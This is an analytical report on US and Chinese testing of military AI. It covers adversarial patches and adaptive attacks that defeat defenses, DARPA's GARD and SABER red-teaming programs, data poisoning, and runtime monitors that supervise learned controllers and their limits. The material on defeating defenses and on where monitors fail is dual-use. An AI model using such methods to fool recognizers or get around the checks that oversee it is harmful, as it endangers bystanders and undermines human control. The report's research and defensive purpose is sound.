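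Researchers often use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with *ε* set to 8/255, which means the attacker may change each color value in a pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A model trained against faint changes across the whole image may have little protection against a sticker, which changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone. The program that searches for the worst-case change can also miss it, and then the model never learns to resist it.

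Adversarial training is also slow. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained an object detector this way on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Each pass through the data took about 32 hours on ten graphics processors, so the full ten passes took nearly two weeks. Newer processors are faster, but the training time would still matter to an office that retrains its recognizer every month.

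### Why a defense that passes known attacks may fail

Digital attacks often rely on fine detail, so one easy defense is to compress each image before the model processes it, which removes some of that detail. This works until an attacker learns of the compression and designs a pattern that survives it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

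Liu and colleagues measured the difference by placing 100-by-100-pixel patches in COCO photographs and scoring the detector's mean average precision from 0 to 100. This score rises when a detector finds more of the objects and gives fewer false alarms.

| Defense | No attack | Attack on the detector alone | Attack designed for the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
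| Smoothing the image | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Compression seemed to repair most of the damage from the known attack. But when the attack was designed to defeat compression, the detector scored only 3.6 points higher than it did with no defense. A testing office that stopped at the third column would have approved a defense that an informed enemy could largely overcome.

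Researchers do not reliably find the best attack on their own defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses published at leading conferences, even though their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single method would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate the design of such attacks.

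### What GARD built

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program tried to end this cycle. DARPA's *GARD* describes most defenses of the time as working only against particular attacks. The program aimed to develop a theory of what makes a model vulnerable, build defenses against broad classes of attack, and test them in realistic scenarios.

GARD's most lasting products are probably its testing tools, which DARPA released to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). Armory is a virtual testbed in which researchers run a defense against known attacks and then vary the scenario. It takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that GARD expanded. Google Research contributed a set of defenses known to be broken, so that evaluators could practice finding the faults. Bruce Draper, who ran GARD, compared this openness to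 cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and invite others to break them.

The program's best-known dataset is APRICOT. Braunegg and colleagues at the research organization MITRE printed 60 patches designed to make detectors falsely report one of ten objects, such as a person, a suitcase or an apple. In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 photos of the patches in public places.

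The patches worked much less well when photographed in the street than when pasted into digital images. Patches designed for one detector made it report the intended object 50% of the time in the digital images, but 17% of the time in the photographs. For a second detector, the rate fell from 39% to 3%. Some of the drop may be due to size, since a patch filled only about 2% of a typical photograph. Making a detector report any object at the patch was easier, and the first detector did so 43% of the time. The type of object matters for the drone, because an imaginary tank could lead to an attack, while an imaginary bus might do no harm.

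DARPA also funded the Segment and Complete defense, which uses a second model to find the patch, blacks it out, and passes the rest of the image to the detector. Liu and colleagues trained the second model by the worst-case method, which raised the score under attack from 18.7 to 40.5. A further step fills in the outline of the patch, raising the score to 44.0. This step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the patch is one of the expected shapes and sizes and the second model's outline is close enough to the truth, but an attacker who fools the second model badly can break that second condition.

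The defense also worked on xView, a set of overhead images closer to what a drone's camera captures. When attacked with a patch of 75 by 75 pixels, the detector scored 7.1 without the defense and 23.0 with it. But it scored only 27.2 with no attack, so even a perfect defense would have left it weak at recognizing objects.

On 138 real photographs from APRICOT, the defense cut the number of successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). With so few photographs, the percentages are less precise than they look. *PAD* (2024) later reported a similar rate, 2.27%, for a defense that had never seen a patch in training, which matters because an enemy won't supply examples in advance.

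Liu and colleagues used the strongest adaptive attack they could find, so their results are better evidence that their defense works. But they tested it themselves, as the inventors of the thirteen broken defenses had done with theirs.

GARD ended in fiscal year 2024. The Pentagon requested $10 million for that year and nothing for 2025. DefenseScoop reports that DARPA gave some of the tools to the CDAO, which could adapt them for the rest of the department. Turek called the program's defenses state of the art. The transfer makes the tools available to program offices, but it doesn't show that any weapon uses them.

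### How robust are models now?

Research since GARD has not produced a general defense. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) concludes that no defense is at once robust in practice, proven to work and able to scale to large models. Adversarial training still works against the attacks it covers, but it scales poorly, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other defenses are mathematically proven to stop any change below a certain size from altering the model's answer. That size is typically smaller than changes people can't see, so the proof doesn't cover a visible change such as a sticker.

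Published robustness scores have also tended to be too high. *Auto-ART* describes how Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of four attacks and often found them at least ten percentage points less robust than reported. It also describes a study that tried nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths on sixteen models. When the attacker could choose the most damaging combination, the models did worse than random guessing. A real attacker may not have that choice, because some attacks need access or equipment that is hard to get, but a tester who reports results for only one type of attack assumes the enemy will use that type.

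The loss of accuracy in robust models is easy to underestimate, because researchers often compare a robust model with an ordinary model of the same design, when a buyer could choose the best ordinary model of any design. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) therefore compares robust models, including 98 for the main CIFAR-10 test, with the leading ordinary models. Most of this research uses small photographs of everyday things, and a classified military model could be more or less robust than the public ones.

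Vehicles face similar problems. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a February 2026 survey, describes a poster that blends into the road surface and makes a car's software detect an object that isn't there. Researchers have confirmed the effect with physical posters. According to the survey, systems that use laser scanners, which measure distance directly, are also vulnerable.

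### Why a laboratory result may not hold in the field

Laboratory attackers usually have advantages that an enemy would not. In DARPA's account of earlier research, they can often read the model's weights and control every pixel it receives. They also tend to attack single images, whereas a drone flying past a painted tank records it from many distances and angles, in changing light and weather, and its camera processes each frame before the model receives it. DARPA therefore treats published success rates as an upper bound on what those attacks would achieve in battle. The fall from 50% to 17% in APRICOT supports this, and its photographers, who used phones in peacetime, had easier conditions than a battle would offer.

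A weapon can also be more vulnerable than the AI model inside it. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work was "overly focused on the model" and that an enemy could also attack the weapon's surroundings, sensors, data links and development process. For example, an enemy who can't read the model's weights may be able to break into the database that supplies its next round of training.

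SABER, which DARPA announced in March 2025, is meant to measure these risks with a red team, a group that plays the enemy. Three months earlier, the Pentagon's manual on testing AI had started requiring testers to try to deceive or corrupt the models in their systems. The Pentagon already had well-established procedures for cybersecurity red teams, but DARPA found no well-developed capability, suitable tools or model procedures for attacks on AI in the field.

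### How SABER's red team works

Companies develop the attack tools, and a government team uses them against ground vehicles and drones that other DARPA or government programs have already built. The attackers start without passwords, model weights or backdoors. During the program they also try different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none, which should show how much each piece of stolen information would help an enemy.

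The program has two nine-month exercises, with experiments after one, three, six and nine months. The first experiment uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. Each event lasts at least a week.

In the first exercise, an uncrewed ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain to a destination. It probably has cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, radar and laser scanners, and the red team has to consider how to affect more than one of them. In the second, a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras flies a reconnaissance or strike mission without a human pilot. The red team may use printed objects, hacking, jamming or poisoned data. It gets no credit for taking over the steering directly, because the aim is to find weaknesses in the AI.

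Bastian (2025), in a presentation to bidders, gives the formula for the red team's effectiveness:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*<sub>P</sub>*P* + *θ*<sub>T</sub>*T* + *θ*<sub>C</sub>*C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each adjusted to a common scale. The three weights marked *θ* add up to one. The team scores higher when it does more damage, works faster or spends less.

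Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometers per hour and an attack slows it to 12, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.4 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2. If the team then causes the same slowdown with *T* and *C* both at 0.3, *R* rises 25%, to 2.5. The program's target for the third experiment is 20% above the baseline, so the team could reach it without slowing the vehicle further. That is reasonable, since an enemy is more likely to use a cheaper attack.

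The version for drones appears to contain a mistake. The presentation calculates *P* by dividing the drone's failure rate under attack by its normal success rate. If a drone normally succeeds 80% of the time, an attack that makes it fail 40% of the time gives a *P* of 0.5, and one that makes it fail every time gives 1.25, so the more destructive attack would get the lower score. Elsewhere, the same slide defines the numerator as performance under attack, which would fix the problem and is presumably what DARPA means.

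Average speed is also a poor measure of danger to people. The red team scores well if its attack makes the vehicle detect rocks that aren't there, because the vehicle slows down. But an attack that makes the vehicle miss a person on the track may leave its average speed unchanged, or even raise it. In the drone exercise, a strike on a civilian truck and a harmless crash in a field could both count as failed missions. Bastian's slides list "overall vehicle safety" among the things an attack might affect, so testers may record it separately, but the formula doesn't include it.

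SABER covers models that interpret sensor data and excludes generative AI, as the Pentagon's testing manual does. Its researchers don't have to fix the vulnerabilities they find. When a bidder asked about defense, DARPA replied in its list of frequently asked questions (2025) that the program "is not interested in defense", though it promised in another answer that the red team will share feedback with the teams whose systems it attacks. SABER's tools and procedures are meant for DOT&E and US Cyber Command, among others.

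### What SABER had reported by late 2026

DARPA had planned to start in November 2025 but awarded its first known contracts on February 1, 2026. An award notice in SAM Daily (2026) lists $3.9 million for BAE Systems, and BidPulsar, a contract database, lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin on the same day. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, or about 0.1 percent of the Pentagon's portfolio for autonomy and AI in a single year. There may be other contracts, but the Pentagon spends far less on finding out how an enemy could defeat these systems than on building them.

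BAE's contract runs until the end of January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026). If the program has kept to its original timetable since February, with four months of preparation, the ground vehicle had undergone three of its four experiments by early December 2026. DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

The lack of public results doesn't show whether the attacks worked. SABER is a secret-level program, and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. The secrecy is reasonable because a report on how to stop an American vehicle could help an enemy do it. But GARD invited outsiders to look for mistakes in its defenses, and outsiders can't check SABER's work in the same way. If a program manager reports that a vehicle survived the red team's attacks, Congress will have to trust that the red team was good.

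### Chinese work on testing against attack

The most relevant Chinese study comes from inside the PLA. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) work at the Systems Engineering Institute of the Academy of Military Science, and another of the academy's institutes publishes the journal in which their paper appeared. *AI-Assisted Security Testing Techniques for Intelligent Systems* reviews ways of finding security flaws in deep learning systems and concentrates on two parts of the process.

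One method is to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of examples with known answers that let testers compare systems. APRICOT is a benchmark of this kind. The other is to generate test cases, using software to produce new inputs that are likely to expose mistakes. For the tank recognizer, a program might vary the angle, fog and paint on a simulated truck until the recognizer labels it a tank, then save that image for the engineers.

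Fixed benchmarks and generated test cases make up for each other's weaknesses. A fixed benchmark is fair, but it becomes less useful as developers learn what is in it. Generated cases avoid this problem because they keep changing, but that makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. Neither fully replaces an adaptive attack, because a generator explores only the kinds of change its designers thought of, and the attacks that broke the thirteen defenses in 2020 depended on people studying each defense. This dependence on people may be decreasing. SABER aims to develop an AI agent that recommends which attacks to try on a given system, so researchers in both countries expect AI to take over some of this work.

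Chen and colleagues' review covers other people's research, so it has no new results to compare with those of Liu and colleagues. The English abstract describes a framework for AI-assisted testing, while the Chinese one describes only a comparison and summary of existing work. Both abstracts begin with the use of AI across the economy and society, and neither mentions weapons. Chen and colleagues' employer makes a military interest likely, but the PLA may not test its weapons this way.

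Their term for what they test, 安全性, can mean either "safety" or "security", like *anquan*. The English abstract uses "security", which fits the emphasis on finding vulnerabilities.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) study software that classifies targets in air combat, a subject much closer to the battlefield. In *Generalization and Robustness Evaluation Method for Target Classification*, first presented at a conference in December 2023, they say this software lacks a good method for judging its reliability. They propose rating a classifier by three elements, "data + algorithm + platform".

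Rating all three makes sense because any of them could cause the drone's recognizer to fail. Its training photographs might show only clean tanks, the model might respond to irrelevant patterns in the background, or the drone's processor might be unable to run the full model. Testing the algorithm alone would catch only the second problem. SABER examines the whole system for the same reason, but it also looks at how an enemy might get in.

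Yang and colleagues use both black-box and white-box evaluations to measure the classifier's robustness and its generalization, which is how well it handles examples it hasn't seen. A black-box evaluation uses only the classifier's answers, while a white-box evaluation also uses what happens inside the model. White-box evaluation can help testers find the cause of an error and lets them search for worst cases much more efficiently.

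The abstract gives no scores, and its claim that these evaluations "fundamentally" guarantee reliability is too strong. A rating can show that a classifier resisted the attacks in the test, but the next attack may be different, as Liu and colleagues' results for compression show. An academic conference paper is also weak evidence of what tests Chinese combat aircraft have to pass.

The two countries' research is connected, though how closely is unclear. Anyone, including PLA researchers, could download GARD's tools for free. A 2021 paper on patches that blind object detectors lists a Xiaohui Kuang among its authors, and Liu and colleagues cite it in their DARPA-funded work. The Academy of Military Science review also has an author named Kuang Xiaohui. If they are the same person, American researchers were defending against attacks that a PLA scientist had helped publish.

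### Is the aim to keep the weapon working or to prevent harm?

DARPA presented GARD as both a safety program and a defense against enemies. In 2021 it called deception a "safety challenge" and gave the example of an attack on a self-driving vehicle. In its budget documents, it stressed that enemies could take control of autonomous systems or alter the conclusions of decision-support software, and it promised AI fit for "adversarial environments".

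SABER's stated purpose is closer to combat reliability. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that success would let troops "trust the AI to complete their mission". The call for proposals also expresses concern that known weaknesses could make the department less willing to adopt AI. Bastian spoke of preventing "real harm on the battlefield", meaning harm that an enemy causes by attacking American systems. Yang and colleagues likewise want a classifier that is reliable in air combat. Chen and colleagues want to find security flaws, and the harm this would prevent depends on where the system is used.

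An enemy might deliberately make trucks look like tanks to a target-recognition system, either to use up the other side's missiles or to get it blamed for killing civilians. Protecting the system from deception therefore often protects bystanders too, since a defense that corrects the error can prevent both a wasted missile and a truck driver's death.

The two aims conflict when the deception works the other way, as in Turek's example of a tank that is mistaken for a school bus. Engineers can catch more disguised tanks by loosening the recognizer's threshold, but this endangers real school buses even as it improves the score under attack.

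Adversarial training minimizes whatever loss the engineers choose, so it is up to them to decide which mistakes are worse. A standard loss penalizes mistaking a tank for a bus about as much as mistaking a bus for a tank. Engineers could penalize the second error a hundred times as heavily, and accept that the system would miss a few more disguised tanks. None of the stated aims of GARD, SABER or the two Chinese studies includes deciding how to weigh these errors.

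## Can the behavior of an autonomous system that learns be guaranteed?

Hidden test sets and red teams can reveal failures, but they can't show that none are left. Under aviation's stricter standard, engineers must show that flight software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the aerospace company Collins, Cofer (2020) points out that a trained network can't meet this standard in the usual way, because engineers can't trace its behavior back to requirements.

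DARPA launched its Assured Autonomy program in 2017 to find other ways of giving such guarantees. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the aim as "continual assurance", both while engineers design a system and while it operates. The approach has four parts:

1. Before use, engineers prove mathematically that the system will stay within stated limits, given certain assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings.
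2. During use, a monitor checks whether conditions have become unfamiliar or the vehicle is getting close to a limit.
3. If so, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers can verify.
4. An assurance case ties all this together, and engineers update it as new evidence comes in.

### Steering along a runway by camera

As a test problem, Boeing gave the program TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how far its nose points off course. A short piece of handwritten code turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

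*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Each run began at a random time of day and in random weather, with the aircraft up to 8 meters off the centerline and up to 30 degrees off course. To succeed, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 meters of the centerline in ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. It succeeded in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

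TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway at an intersection where the markings disappeared. It also behaved erratically on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture. The erratic behavior stopped when the team turned off shadows in the simulator. When they replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position, every failed run they repeated met the requirement, so the failures came from the network, not the steering program.

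The team then retrained the network in three ways.

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Same, with conditions spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures from the problem stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version had the best overall results, but it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody meant to deploy. Their method finds faults and helps engineers fix them, but it can't prove that a network is safe, even if every run succeeds.

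### What a proof covers

It is hard to prove anything about a network that works from pictures. Engineers can easily specify a range of positions, such as anywhere within 11 meters of the centerline, but to specify a range of pictures they would have to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way around this for a similar taxiing controller, which uses pictures shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. Its steering rule is

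*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

where *p* is the estimated distance from the centerline in meters, *θ* is the estimated heading error in degrees, and *φ* is the steering angle. If the aircraft is 5 meters to one side and pointing 10 degrees further away, the rule steers it back by about 8 degrees. If the network mistakes 5 meters right for 5 meters left, the correction shrinks to less than 1 degree and the aircraft keeps drifting toward the edge.

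The proof works as follows:

1. The researchers trained a second network, called a generator, to draw what the camera would see from any position and heading. It learned from 10,000 simulated pictures of a 200-meter stretch of runway.
2. They connected the generator to the controller. The combined network takes a position and heading, plus two numbers for variations such as how visible the painted dashes are, and produces a steering angle.
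3. They divided all positions and headings into small cells and used existing verification software to find every steering angle the network could produce in each cell.
4. From the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, including too many rather than too few.
5. They marked every cell off the runway as unsafe and worked backward, marking any cell from which the aircraft might reach an unsafe one.

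An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can't leave the runway. One that starts in a marked cell might also be safe, because the fourth step overestimates where the aircraft can go. Katz and colleagues guaranteed that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and bring it close to the center within a few seconds.

This guarantee holds only for pictures that the generator can draw. If it never draws shadows or intersections, the proof doesn't cover them, and those were two of the things that caused errors in Boeing's network. The researchers measured how closely the generator could reproduce each of its training pictures, which is a useful check but can't reveal what was missing from them.

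Changing the assumptions can change the result. *SAVER* (2024), which describes a statistical verification tool, added random noise to the pictures in the same taxiing problem. An aircraft that started 5 meters off the centerline and 10 degrees off course had less than a 90% chance of being within 1 meter of the line after taxiing 100 meters. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which used pictures without that noise and set the easier requirement of staying on the runway.

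*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) identifies modeling the camera and the network as the main challenge, because light, weather and camera faults vary so much. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) looks for the assumptions about the network that would make the whole aircraft safe. Engineers still have to check on real pictures that the network meets those assumptions.

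The problem is worse for the tank-spotting drone than it is with runways, because an enemy may disguise its vehicles. To prove that the drone never reports a truck as a tank, engineers would need a model of every truck from every angle, in all weather, with anything an enemy might have painted on it.

### The monitor and the switch

Collins accepted that the taxiing network might behave unexpectedly, so it added safeguards. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's position without the network. One uses GPS, another uses conventional image-processing software to find the centerline, and the third uses motion sensors. A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. It prefers GPS, uses the image software if GPS is missing or less accurate, and falls back on the motion sensors if both fail.

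A component called the contingency manager then chooses whether the aircraft continues at normal speed, slows down or halts. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft doesn't have to stop at every doubtful picture. A fourth monitor checks whether the current picture resembles the training data, which helps decide when the network can resume normal control.

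To test the design, Collins deliberately trained networks badly, one only on morning pictures and another only on afternoon pictures. It ran the first at four in the afternoon and the second at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer presents these as individual demonstrations and gives no success rate over many runs. DARPA reports that in a live exercise with a small aircraft, the program's tools steered it around an obstacle and stopped it when something obscured the camera.

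Collins's proof covers the selector and the contingency manager, both generated automatically from formal specifications. It shows that they will always choose the action the specification calls for. The proof does not cover the network or the accuracy of the GPS reading.

A monitor also has to be more trustworthy than the thing it watches. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that if designers put the monitor inside the learned component, they either lose that extra trustworthiness or have to assure the whole component to the monitor's higher standard. Cofer raises a more basic doubt about whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for an aircraft on a runway, because GPS and a map can locate it without image recognition. But if a monitor could reliably tell tanks from trucks, the drone wouldn't need its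 recognizer.

Choosing a safe backup can also be hard. An aircraft in flight can't stop. Stopping is usually safe for one that is taxiing, though not if another is about to land behind it, and Collins made minimizing unnecessary stops a requirement.

### Keeping the argument up to date

Collins also built an assurance case for the taxiing system. Its top-level claims cover the overall design, the variety of monitors, the correctness of the selector and contingency manager, and the actions they take. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that international standards require such a case to state its assumptions explicitly. These assumptions matter most when a system moves to a new place. For example, an assurance case that relies on GPS may be sound at an American airfield but invalid near a Russian jammer.

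*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), a paper funded by Assured Autonomy, describes a "dynamic" assurance case, which combines the written argument with measured confidence. For example, if GPS accuracy fell during a mission, confidence in the claim that the monitors can locate the aircraft would fall, and operators could limit the aircraft to slow taxiing.

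This is the least developed of the program's four parts. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), which also used a taxiing aircraft, noted that further learning can invalidate an assurance case officials have already accepted, but it left updates during operation to future work. Its demonstration avoided the problem because the aircraft's network had learned only before use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes linking evidence from design, operation and later changes, but its case study is an illustrative nuclear inspection rather than a system in service.

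Another Assured Autonomy team, from HRL Laboratories, worked with the Army on a small off-road vehicle. The team wrote computer-checked safety proofs based on a mathematical model, then added a monitor that measures how far the real vehicle departs from the model and can warn that the proofs may no longer apply. A third group worked on an undersea vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed. All three demonstrations concerned safe movement, and none involved choosing a target. At the end of the first phase, program manager Sandeep Neema said that important work remained before anyone could deploy these technologies.

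### What later work has added

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a safety filter on VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet that the US Air Force uses for research. The filter lets the pilot fly normally until the aircraft gets close to a limit, then gradually mixes in a backup maneuver such as returning to level flight.

To decide when to intervene, the filter calculates what would happen if the backup maneuver began now:

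*h*<sub>I</sub>(*x*) = min { *h*<sub>b</sub>(*x*<sub>T</sub>), min over 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T* of *h*(*x*<sub>t</sub>) }

- *x* is the aircraft's current state, including its position and speed.
- *x*<sub>t</sub> is its predicted state after *t* seconds of the backup maneuver, and *T* is how far ahead the filter looks.
- *h* is the margin to the limit, which is negative if the aircraft breaks the limit.
- *h*<sub>b</sub> is zero or more if the aircraft has reached a condition, such as level flight, in which the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

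Suppose a jet is diving through 1,500 meters and must stay above 1,000. Its margin is now 500 meters, but if it would lose another 450 while pulling up, its smallest margin during the maneuver is 50. The filter therefore has to start taking control while the jet is still well above the limit.

In all 14 test scenarios, spread over five flights, the filter enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and permitted airspace, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The pilot was human, but the filter can supervise an AI pilot in the same way because it doesn't depend on how the commands were chosen. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) had predicted that monitors of this general kind were the most likely short-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

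The F-16 filter still depends on a model of how the aircraft moves. If battle damage changed how the jet handled, the predicted pull-up might be wrong. The filter also needs limits that instruments can measure, and a rule like "don't attack a truck" is harder to write as a formula than an altitude floor.

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program, announced in 2022, combines neural networks with explicit rules and facts. For example, a network might detect that a vehicle has wheels and an open cargo bed, and the system would then use a written rule to classify it as something other than a tank. Engineers can inspect the rule and prove that the system always follows it. But if the network mistakes the wheels for tracks, the system will still get the wrong answer, even though it applies the rule correctly.

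Assurance cases and monitoring during use have also reached the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems.

### How Chinese researchers score drone swarms

Chinese military-linked papers on drone swarms mostly assess how well a swarm performs, not whether it will stay within limits. In *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* (2020), Liang, Hou and colleagues at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University summarize the first phase of Assured Autonomy. They thought China lagged behind the United States in swarm testing and lacked a theory, standards, a shared test environment and methods for judging how well drones cooperate in combat.

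They divide the evaluation of a swarm into its communications network, its algorithms and the abilities that emerge when the drones work together. To test the network, they simulated two swarms of 100 drones and gave each drone a share *S*<sub>i</sub> of the network's total importance. The share depends on how many links the drone has and how much the network suffers without it, and experts decide how much each factor counts. The swarm's resilience is then

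*D* = −Σ *S*<sub>i</sub> ln *S*<sub>i</sub>

*D* is highest when all the drones are equally important, so the enemy has no key drone to shoot down. For 100 drones, the maximum is about 4.61. The two swarms scored 4.41 and 4.49, and the higher-scoring swarm stayed better connected when simulated attackers destroyed drones.

Liang and colleagues want testers to find out when an algorithm works, when it doesn't and which examples make it fail, first in simulation under extreme conditions and then in combat trials. The Berkeley and Boeing researchers did something similar with TaxiNet. Liang and colleagues also want to know whether an enemy could break in and take control.

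Many Chinese evaluations organize their measurements in an indicator tree, with the overall score at the top, broad abilities on the branches, and measurable indicators at the ends. Yan and Liu's *Combination weighting based cloud model evaluation of autonomous capability of ground-attack UAV* (2023), also from the Air Force Engineering University, uses 19 indicators on five branches: sensing, planning, combat, "safety management" and learning. Fifteen experts scored the drone that the paper discusses in most detail.

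The weights combine expert judgment with a formula. Experts compare the indicators in pairs and judge which matters more. The formula gives more weight to indicators that vary more among the drones being compared, on the theory that these better distinguish good drones from bad ones. Yan and Liu's published weights imply that the formula counted for about 77% of the final weighting and the experts for 23%. As a result, the weight of the drone's ability to survive fell from the experts' 3.7% to 2.1%, while the weight of ground attack rose from 5.5% to 7.9%.

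Weighting indicators by how much they vary between candidates can give little or no weight to a safety problem that all the candidates share. If three candidate drones all mistake trucks for tanks equally often, the usual formula gives that error rate a weight of zero, however high it is. Yan and Liu modify the formula to make the weights less extreme, but the indicator that varies least still gets the least weight from the data.

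### Current Chinese practice

In *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) still complained of unclear indicators, vague standards and backward methods. Newer papers use more machine learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of them from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, ran 700 simulated battles between a red and a blue side for *Evaluation and analysis of unmanned aerial vehicle cluster combat effectiveness*. They measured 14 indicators and trained a model to predict each battle's effectiveness score, which combines the share of drones that survive with the share of targets destroyed.

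The model explained about two-thirds of the variation in scores for battles that were not in its training data. The researchers then calculated how much each indicator contributed to the predictions, and the ability to adapt to the environment contributed most. A high value for one strike indicator, apparently the number of munitions, lowered the predicted score. Extra munitions may slow a swarm down, or this may be a quirk of the simulation. The method explains the simulated war, so it depends on a model of the environment, as the American proofs do.

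Other recent papers follow the same pattern. Engineers from the state company that designs Shenyang's fighters co-wrote *Evaluation of Air Combat Effectiveness Based on System Dynamics* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025), which also simulates swarm combat. *Knowledge Graph-based evaluation of uav swarm combat effectiveness* (Li, Yang et al., 2026), co-written by someone who works in an army equipment office, aims to draw more of the evaluation directly from simulation data. *Intelligent evaluation of the robustness of unmanned swarms in cooperative sensing scenario* (Shen, Ma et al., 2025) studies how swarms hold up under different attacks. *Autonomous Ability Evaluation Method for Intelligent Decision System Based on Machine Learning* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) generates test cases for decision software and judges its reliability by how well it handles new situations and disturbances.

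CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems*, a voluntary standard from September 2025, sets out the indicator tree in detail. Experts rank the indicators, the spread of the data determines how far apart their weights are, and the result is a score between 0 and 1. Universities, companies and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences drafted the standard, so it is weaker evidence of PLA practice than the papers from PLA universities.

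### Do the indicators include harm to people?

None of the indicators in these Chinese evaluations directly measures harm to civilians or friendly forces. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a swarm that destroyed its targets and a nearby village would score the same as one that destroyed only the targets. Yan and Liu's "safety management" branch, which has about 12% of the total weight, consists of monitoring the drone's health and resisting jamming and deception. Yan and Liu insist that the final decision stay with humans, but they don't score how well humans can make it.

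The CICC standard comes closest. It requires drones to keep a safe distance from obstacles, which could include people and buildings, and it counts how often drones in a swarm avoid conflicts with one another. Its accuracy formula also counts non-targets that the system mistakes for targets. But its section on "safety control" covers position estimates, fault detection, energy use and repairing the network after an attack.

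These papers measure combat effectiveness, and an American study of a swarm's combat effectiveness might count the same things. Comparing them only with a DARPA safety program would exaggerate the difference between the countries. The papers also don't show that Chinese engineers neglect formal proof. In 2014, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the space industry published a formal verification of the program that guides a lunar lander's descent. The program was conventional software, not a neural network, but verifying it required much the same kind of reasoning about a moving vehicle.

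### When the less safe system wins

Suppose a weighted score gives detection a weight of 0.5, survival 0.3 and safety 0.2, and that safety in this example means avoiding harm to bystanders.

| | Detection | Survival | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

System A scores higher overall than B, despite being far less safe, because it is better at detection and survival. B would score higher if the weight of safety were raised above about 22% and the other weights were reduced in proportion. But a third system with perfect detection and survival and the same safety score as A would still beat B until the weight of safety reached 30%.

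A minimum threshold is more dependable. If every system must score at least 0.6 for safety before anyone calculates the total, A is rejected, however well it detects tanks. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and above it, better performance can again outweigh extra safety. The threshold also has to apply to the right property, because under Yan and Liu's definition of safety management, A could pass easily by being hard to jam.

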